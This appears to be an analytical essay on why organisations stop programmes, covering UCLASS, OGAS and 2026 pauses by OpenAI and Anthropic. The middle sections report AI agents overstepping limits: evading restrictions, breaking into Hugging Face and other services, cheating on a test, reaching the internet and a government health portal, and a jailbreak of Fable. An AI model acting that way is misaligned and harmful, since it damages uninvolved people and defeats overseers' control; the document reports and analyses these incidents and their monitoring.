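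The records of the officials involved also give some reason to doubt that they were protecting pilots. The committee that weakened the strike mission in 2012 represented all the services. Its chairman, Admiral James Winnefeld, had been a fighter pilot, but the stated need for surveillance was real, because the United States was leaving Afghanistan and expected to have fewer bases for its drones. Ray Mabus, the civilian head of the Navy, said in April 2015 that the F-35 should be the last piloted strike fighter the Navy ever bought. Robert Work, the Pentagon's second-ranking official when it chose the tanker, had helped write a 2008 study arguing for an unmanned strike aircraft on carriers, so he was unlikely to cancel one out of loyalty to pilots.

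The pilots' preferences may still have weakened the navy's support for UCLASS. Few senior naval officers defended it with determination when it competed with the F-35 for money, and a service that badly wanted the strike aircraft might have fought harder for it. DARPA's autonomous land vehicle had similarly weak support in the army. But no published document shows a campaign to kill UCLASS, and cost and the disagreement over its mission are better-supported explanations.

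The Navy could also still adopt a strike aircraft later. If pilots did prefer the tanker because it seemed not to threaten their jobs, they may have misjudged it, since the Navy will learn much of what it needs to operate armed versions from the tanker.

### How to tell rivalry from technical doubt

An office that opposes a programme will nearly always give a technical or financial reason, because the threat to its own budget would not persuade anyone else. Other evidence is more useful for judging whether rivalry was the motive.

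| Evidence | Suggests rivalry | Suggests honest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Mainly offices that would lose money, staff or authority | Also experts and offices with nothing to lose |
| When they objected | After learning who would run the programme, or after a successful test | Before anyone knew who would run it, or after a failed test |
| What they funded instead | Their own version of the same technology | A cheaper way to do the job, or nothing |
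| What would satisfy them | Ownership of the programme | Better test results or a lower price |

Evidence of this kind helps only when it would be surprising under one of the explanations. Outsiders can learn little from Garbuzov's complaint about the cost, because a finance minister would probably have complained whether or not rivalry was involved. They can learn much more from the ministries' own computer systems. An office that honestly thought computerised management was too complex or too expensive would not have bought a separate system and made it incompatible with everyone else's. The evidence of rivalry over OGAS is therefore strong, although the doubts about cost were also sound.

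The Navy's case looks different because elected politicians and officers from several services disagreed about the mission in public, and the argument began before the X-47B had landed on a ship. The objectors did not build a rival unmanned strike aircraft. The extra money for piloted fighters is the only clear sign of pilots' influence, but the Navy was short of fighters anyway because the F-35 was late and older aircraft were wearing out.

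The date of an office's first recorded objection can mislead, because the office may have objected privately long before. Funding records can also mislead if the work moves into a secret budget, as parts of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining programme, did after Congress stopped funding it in 2003. The most useful documents would be internal ones from before the decision, especially any in which an office offers to drop its objections in return for control. Such an offer is only rumoured in the case of OGAS, and there is no rumour of one for UCLASS.

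## AI systems that act outside their limits

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work after AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised. Usually, the company detected that an agent had acted outside its limits, or heard about it from somebody else, and stopped part of the work. It then set conditions and resumed the work.

### The long-running model

The earliest of these pauses involved a model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026 the company announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company, and it soon behaved in ways the company's tests had not predicted.

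OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Employees told it to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but it followed the competition's instructions to post on a public website. It spent an hour getting around the restrictions that should have stopped it, whereas earlier models had given up. The post did little harm. OpenAI quickly withdrew it but could not undo its effects, because other participants had already copied the method, and an Anthropic model later built on it.

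OpenAI paused internal use of the model after several incidents like this. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to a harmful sequence. When engineers replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

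OpenAI published this account on 20 July, several weeks after restoring access. By then, a much more serious incident had occurred in tests that the company's monitors did not cover.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. Agents working on separate tasks found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI did not allow either for much of this training. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail, and the security team repaired it. The leaders handling the failure did not know about the activity their colleagues had noticed in May. Tests of the models' hacking skills resumed within days.

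Agents in those tests then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its agents the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

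The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack. Most of the agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating. They carried on because they assumed, in their written reasoning, that the scoring system would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to obstruct the others.

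OpenAI had left out many of the protections it gives customers to measure what the models could do without them. Companies test models partly to estimate q, the chance of serious harm in the decision rule, but in this case the testing itself increased q.

OpenAI later found that the safeguards in its customer version could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer systems by a factor of more than 100. It also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That second claim is probably too optimistic as a guide to future incidents, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve the monitor and then evaluated the monitor on the same attack.

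### The August pause

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access. It then reviewed each piece of work separately and let some resume under stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement-learning training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

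OpenAI gave Astra's abilities, as well as the attack, as a reason for the pause. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It said that it "cannot rule out" that level in a statement included in an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

The Preparedness Framework calls for a halt at that level, but OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. It continued some training and testing because they met the new security requirements, and put a significant amount of other work on hold. This is compatible with the framework, which lets work resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but much then depends on the company's own view of what is adequate.

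Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that he also said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The pause therefore cost OpenAI little immediate revenue, and outsiders would not see any effect on its products until much later.

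### The September pause and its date

On 20 September an agent in training was assigned to find information about the writer of a blog post. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it within another three minutes, according to Mediafax's Romanian-language report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

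The training run nevertheless continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI had expected it to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it themselves, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In August OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, responders should pause the work if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was one of these, OpenAI met its detection target but took far too long to stop the run.

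News reports give different dates for the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* and the Indian news agency IANS (2026) give 2 September, but OpenAI's incident report, which Business Standard quotes at length, gives 20 September. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI later posted that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also supports 20 September. The 2 September date is therefore wrong, probably because someone left out a zero.

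OpenAI seems to have counted those 11 days from when it stopped the affected run. It later decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, dates that decision to Friday 25 September or just after. Most of the paused work may therefore have stopped for only about six days.

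The Associated Press connected the pause with cases from the summer in which OpenAI's agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. OpenAI had disclosed a review of those cases a few hours before it decided to halt the work. OpenAI's incident report instead attributes the pause to the events of 20 September, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) makes the same distinction.

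The report is the better evidence of the stated reason, but it puts about five days between the incident and the wider pause. Bad publicity about the government websites may have hurried the decision. OpenAI may also have needed the time to investigate, because it found other cases in which agents had reached outside services. Its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of these cases.

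OpenAI set two conditions for resuming the programme it paused in September: confirming that it had closed the gap and making more attempts to break its own defences. It also decided never to resume training the model involved.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic

OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding an agent like this keeps it off customers' computers, where a mistake could affect many people before the company noticed.

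In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, Yicai reported. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

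In mid-August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios presented this as a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. But on 31 August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' cyber abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic paused some kinds of work rather than whole models, so the two statements can both be true, but the companies differed less than the August headlines suggested.

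The table compares these halts with the delay Anthropic announced on 30 November.

| Company and date (2026) | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Length | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before July | Internal use of the long-running model | Training of other research models | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | Ended several weeks before 20 July | New tests, training and monitoring |
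| OpenAI, July and August | Risky research work, then reinforcement-learning training on models intended for release | Smaller training runs and tests | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | Two weeks for most of the training, longer for the largest run | Stronger security and more evidence of good behaviour |
| OpenAI, 20 September | One training run, then all training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | An agent's access to the live internet | 11 days from the first stop | A confirmed repair and more security tests |
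| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's possession of the model | Unreliable behaviour in internal tests | October release shelved | – |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Other training | Improving alignment and security | Several weeks | – |
| Anthropic, 30 November | First stage of training for its latest model | – | Safety | Delay of about six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety |

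### What changed when work resumed

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without access to the live internet. It has built what it calls an "offline world", a large indexed collection of stored web pages that agents can search. The policy is to last until better safeguards justify wider access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI did not describe those safeguards. Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access two weeks earlier, according to InfoCom.

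Training AI systems offline has drawbacks. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI explained in September that training depends on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the gain in safety would justify this for a company acting alone. OpenAI chose a less drastic policy, which restricts what models can reach but does not require researchers to move to the data centres. However, the company sells agents that browse the web for customers, and they may learn to do this less well from stored pages than from live ones.

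The September agent was already supposed to be offline, so a rule against internet access would not have prevented the incident. Restrictions have to hold even when an agent keeps looking for a way around them. OpenAI responded by adding two independent barriers, either of which should block the kind of access the agent had gained.

Persistent agents are hard to contain, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of two barriers stops 99% of attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 will get past both. But if agents make 10,000 attempts during training, the chance that at least one will succeed is about 63%. The chance is higher if the agents learn from their failures, or if one engineer's mistake weakens both barriers.

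OpenAI therefore had teams of its own agents attack the new defences. Business Standard reported that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside world, and that OpenAI then repaired the software and tightened its restrictions. The tests also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used outside the company.

OpenAI's final result, as quoted by Asianet Newsable, was that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. Detection was not enough in September, when the run continued for more than two hours after the alert.

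OpenAI also wants developers to prepare **safety cases**, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a step is safe enough to take. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those industries do, because new abilities can emerge unexpectedly as models improve.

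OpenAI's safety case for the training run in the September incident assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and the other incidents cast doubt on the second. Having written these assumptions down, the company found it harder to treat the incident as a minor fault and carry on. But OpenAI both wrote and judged the safety case, and it stood to gain from continuing, so an outside check would make such a document much more convincing.

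Monitoring is the third lasting change. Automated detectors check for signs of trouble as a model works and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which can alert staff. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. If OpenAI monitored half of the computing it spends on running models, monitoring would add about 10% to that total.

OpenAI says it will not pass the 20% compute cost of its new safety monitoring on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This cost may matter more in the long run than the pauses. A two-week pause takes about 4% of a year's training time, whereas monitoring adds to the cost c of every project it covers for as long as the monitoring continues. OpenAI therefore has a stronger commercial reason to quietly weaken its monitoring than to avoid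 a short pause.

### Why a company would stop

The incidents harmed, or could have harmed, people who had no connection with the tests. On 18 June, for example, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. It opened public files and some private ones, although the authorities said it had not accessed anyone's personal data. OpenAI informed the Australian government on 10 September, a month after discovering the incident.

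By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about its agents' unauthorised actions, and by 23 October the number had passed 100. The company could no longer treat the Hugging Face attack as an isolated accident. Not all of the actions were serious break-ins. Some agents had got around a website's subscription barrier. But each notified organisation can complain, sue or speak to a reporter, and OpenAI expected its review to take months and uncover more cases.

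In the decision rule, the incidents raised the company's estimate of q, and publicity raised L. The organisation in the earlier example had L = 40 and would stop once the chance of serious harm passed 25%. If a public scandal makes the next incident four times as damaging to the organisation, so that L = 160, it will stop at just over 6%. A company can therefore become much more cautious without caring more about the people it might harm.

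Lawmakers and technical experts were also calling on AI companies to slow down, and some members of Congress had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. IANS reported that the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems after Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites, including some belonging to the US government. A company that has already stopped its own work can argue that a law forcing it to stop is unnecessary.

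Researchers inside the companies were worried too. An unnamed source told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally" after the Hugging Face attack and that it had changed how AI companies thought about expanding safely. This evidence is thin, since it comes from one anonymous person, who mentioned nothing like the petition at Google over Project Maven. Still, frontier companies could lose researchers to competitors, as Google could then, so executives have reason to take researchers' concern seriously before it becomes public.

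The effect of a planned share listing is harder to predict. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it listed in November. A company about to list has a reason to pause risky work, because a break-in could frighten investors or lead to lawsuits, but it also has a reason to continue, because slow growth can frighten investors too.

A company with these mixed incentives can gain by announcing a pause prominently and ending it soon, because it gets much of the credit on the day of the announcement and loses more with every day the work is on hold. A short pause may still be sincere, since engineers may be able to repair a fault in two weeks. But the company would have the same incentive to end the pause early if they needed two months.

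### Could a safety pause be a cover story?

Some observers doubted OpenAI's explanation from the start. Yicai reported that some internet users thought the August pause was fashionable marketing. One noted that several managers had recently left OpenAI, and wondered whether "paused for safety" would become AI companies' standard explanation for a disappointing training run. A commenter on the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* suspected that the company wanted to excuse financial results that fell short of investors' hopes.

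The marketing theory is plausible because a company that announces that its model may be too dangerous to train is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. The theory that the run was going badly is also plausible, because a company loses little by pausing such a run.

The danger was real, however. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI accepted responsibility, so OpenAI cannot have invented it as an excuse. OpenAI's account also included embarrassing details that a marketing department would probably have left out. It admitted that one team had noticed warning signs in late May, but that the leaders responding to a related failure in July did not know what those signs meant. In September it admitted that a run had continued for hours after an alert. These admissions are only moderate evidence of sincerity, since outside investigators were already at work and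 OpenAI may have expected the facts to come out anyway.

The financial evidence does little to help choose between the two explanations, because the figures would look the same under either. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to Yicai. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. A company that is falling behind has more use for an excuse, but it also has more to lose by slowing down.

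OpenAI's decision to abandon the model from the September incident has the same problem. Outsiders do not know how good the model was, so they cannot tell whether abandoning it was a real sacrifice. OpenAI pointed out that its training had already been penalising the behaviour correctly, which suggests that it could have argued for keeping the model.

A bad training run could explain one pause, but it is a poor explanation for several pauses at two competing companies, most of which came soon after incidents that the companies had to investigate. The companies may have copied each other's language, but the incidents gave both of them enough reason to stop.

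Safety concerns and poor results can also combine to stop a programme. Suppose L is back at 40 for the example organisation, and disappointing tests reduce its chance of success from 20% to 12%. The chance of serious harm above which it will stop then falls from 25% to 5%. An executive could honestly say that the pause was about safety, because the work would have continued without the danger. But that statement would leave out the disappointing tests, which explain why a fairly small danger was enough.

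Business considerations plausibly influenced which work stopped and for how long, but the claim that the pauses were only marketing is weak. OpenAI went ahead with smaller training runs and its next releases in August, but it could also defend those choices on safety grounds, since smaller runs are less risky and it needed tests to check its safeguards.

### What outsiders could check

METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. They published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's, so the public does not depend entirely on OpenAI's account. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, advised OpenAI on its investigation.

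METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's internal safeguards in a pilot review in 2026. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

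It can be hard to establish whose agent did something. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. KQED noted that OpenAI had not confirmed this. An outside group can record what an agent does to a website, but often only the developer has records showing where the agent came from and what its task was.

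The pauses are harder to check than the attacks because outsiders can see almost no trace of a halt in training, whereas an attack leaves evidence on the victim's computers. Computing records could show that the work stopped. Test results from before each pause could show whether the model had been disappointing, and a reviewer could examine them confidentially to keep technical secrets from competitors. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered the agents' behaviour, so it could not answer the sceptics' question about how well the paused training had been going.

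## Governments that order a company to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves when to pause in 2026, but on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off access to both models for every customer, and Fable stayed offline for 19 days. The order was the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

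The order did not halt any research programme. Anthropic kept both models and could go on developing new ones, so the government had in effect pulled a product from sale. The order may still have hindered research a little, because it also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models.

### From launch to shutdown

In April, Anthropic offered an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to selected partners because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release. Less than three months later, it released a public version (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

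Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came out on 9 June, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public, and its filters blocked requests for help with hacking and some kinds of biology. Mythos had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, a scheme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software.

The administration had already tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report that 9to5Mac summarised. Three days after the launch, at 5:21 pm on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence for any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, to use either model. The letter gave no details of the security concern behind it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

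The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time. It disabled both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

### Was the flaw serious?

Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the researchers' report led to the order.

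Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw was no reason to withdraw a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Its staff tried the same tasks on other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Those models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model that Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, companies could hardly release any new frontier models.

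This is a good answer to the examples in Amazon's report, because the tests show that those vulnerabilities were easy to find. But the tests don't show what Fable would have done if someone had used the same trick on harder software, where its greater ability would matter. Anthropic says that the trick did not unlock that ability, and that testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours without finding a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of attack. An official who had just learned of Amazon's report could not have checked all this quickly.

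The administration said that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, S&P Global (2026) reported. He told the committee that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said such evaluations were the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

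According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards Fable had before and after the repair and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as a security risk. But the researchers may have reached that view only after the order.

The order also fits its stated reason poorly. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, yet the letter would have let Americans continue to use Fable. Officials may have been mainly worried about foreigners, or they may have wanted the model off the market and found export law the quickest way to do that. The second explanation seems more likely, given the earlier attempt to stop the release. Politico reported that officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models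 are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### The terms of the return

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies. He exempted foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic from the licence requirement, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable. Fable returned the next day, but Mythos was still available only to approved organisations.

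Fable came back with an extra classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to a less capable model. It also blocks more harmless programming questions than the old safeguards did. Some users complained that Fable now also refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

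Anthropic's promises went far beyond this one flaw. It agreed to give officials early access to powerful new models, assign staff to work with government testers, supply computing power for government research and share its reports on misuse before publishing them.

It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for jailbreaks, so that companies and officials can agree on which ones are urgent. The proposed score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill the attacker still needs and how easily other people could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak added almost nothing to existing tools and would score low on the first measure.

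### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

While Fable was still offline, officials intervened in the release of OpenAI's next model. On 24 June Sam Altman told employees that the government had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview.

Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the request came out of talks with the offices that advise the president on cybersecurity and on science and technology. She wrote that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. That claim is doubtful if officials had really tried to stop Fable's release a few weeks earlier.

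OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July. The company had accepted the government's reviews but said they were not sustainable, according to Axios.

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that government officials were now deciding which organisations received new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the government had to approve Anthropic's list of Glasswing partners and OpenAI's list for a similar scheme, Daybreak. The White House described participation as voluntary, in effect denying that companies need its permission.

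Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can be legally free to refuse and still expect to suffer for it. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the administration's review process, and what had happened to Fable gave them good reason to believe him.

### What officials gain and lose

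Officials get little credit for the ordinary work people do with an AI model, but they may be blamed if somebody uses it in a major attack. A specific warning makes their position much worse.

Suppose that keeping a model on sale is worth 1 to an official, and that withdrawing it would reduce the chance of a major attack by only 0.1 percentage points because attackers could use other models. If an attack would mean a loss of 200 for the official, withdrawing the model prevents an expected loss of 0.2, which is not worth it. But if the attack followed a warning that the official had ignored, the loss might be 2,000. Withdrawing the model then prevents an expected loss of 2, so the official withdraws it, although the danger to the public is the same in both cases.

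Amazon's report was a warning of this kind, which may explain why officials acted over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor. It may also explain why they relented once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, since they could then at least point to the fix if an attack came later.

Officials also worry about foreign access. In a process called distillation, a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train its own model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often accused Chinese companies such as DeepSeek of doing this. A ban on foreign users makes distillation harder, though a company could still try to use accounts held by Americans.

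Bargaining power is another incentive. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Bove points out that Anthropic's planned share listing would also be harder if the government could switch off its products at any time. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

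The order clearly gave officials leverage, but it is harder to show that they issued it for that purpose. Anthropic had already spent weeks helping the government design a review system, and some of its promises extended work it was doing anyway. Officials also made a similar request of OpenAI, which suggests that their concern went beyond a single uncooperative company.

Economic growth and competition with China give officials reasons to leave companies alone. In May President Trump postponed an executive order on AI a few hours before the planned announcement. CyberScoop reported that a draft would have let the government study new models for 90 days before their release. Trump said he was concerned about harming American companies in their competition with China.

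The final order, which he signed on 2 June, reduced the period to 30 days. David Sacks, an influential adviser who no longer worked in the White House, secured the shorter period and kept the review voluntary when others wanted it compulsory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Ten days after the president signed this concession to the industry, his Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable. The benefits of growth had not changed, but officials could now be held responsible for how they handled a particular model and a particular warning.

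### Is using a chatbot an export?

The Commerce Department based its letter on a rule about helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the rule to foreigners from every country. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether a foreigner who uses Fable is receiving an export at all.

American law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its code or its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The government could reply that distillation lets foreigners copy the model from its answers. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the same rules do not count sharing a finished program with a foreigner inside the country as an export, even though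 engineers can sometimes work out the original code from it.

The rules probably apply to foreign employees who handle the model weights directly. The government's legal case was therefore stronger against some of the people who worked on the models than against the customers who lost access to them.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Four House members, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asks what evidence the department had, whether other models could do the same things, and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to solve the problem first. It also asks whether the department had met a legal requirement to consult other agencies and notify the public. Kessler later told Congress that no other agencies had conducted a review and that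 this type of letter did not require one.

### The voluntary system

The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a gentler process. It gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which companies can let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to qualify.

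The section on these reviews explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. But another section preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could demand a licence for Fable without contradicting the order's wording. The new framework did not exist yet, which is probably one reason officials turned to export law.

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that AI companies had still not seen the details when officials invited them to a briefing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether one had taken place. But Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra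 model, and he called the process productive.

Some secrecy is sensible, because details of the tests could help attackers. But the government could safely publish its definition of a covered model and its general criteria, as Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision to pass or reject a model was based on its safety or on its maker's ties to the White House.

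On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The signatories of the AI Responsibility Accord promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that these commitments are voluntary, although the text allows that they may become law "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing.

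CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December the companies are to set up their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce how they will keep models out of computer systems they are not supposed to enter. By 31 January 2027 they are to set minimum standards for these controls, and their board committees will aim to have met. The Accord gives officials no power to stop a model, but a critical audit, if it reached them, would be another warning that they would find hard to ignore.

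The European Commission has a firmer legal basis for acting. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it ask a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can test the model and negotiate beforehand, and the company has a right to be heard. The Act requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", so companies have no precise threshold here either, but they know who will decide and how they can respond.

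| Measure | Do companies have to obey? | What officials can stop | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter, June 2026 | Yes, unless a court overturns it | Foreigners' use of the named models | Not explained in the letter |
| US executive order's review | No | Nothing directly | Still unpublished in September 2026 |
| White House Accord | No | Nothing | General promises on one page |
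| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Yes, or they risk a fine | A model's availability in the EU | "Necessary and appropriate" |

### A usable brake or an improvised one?

The Fable order took a leading AI model off the market within hours, so the US government evidently has some way to make a company stop. The order looks improvised in most other respects. Officials used a rule meant for military intelligence, did not have other agencies review the decision and, according to Anthropic, presented their evidence only verbally.

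It is unclear who was in charge. Amazon reportedly took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) cites this as one reason to ask whether such decisions depend too much on a few individuals.

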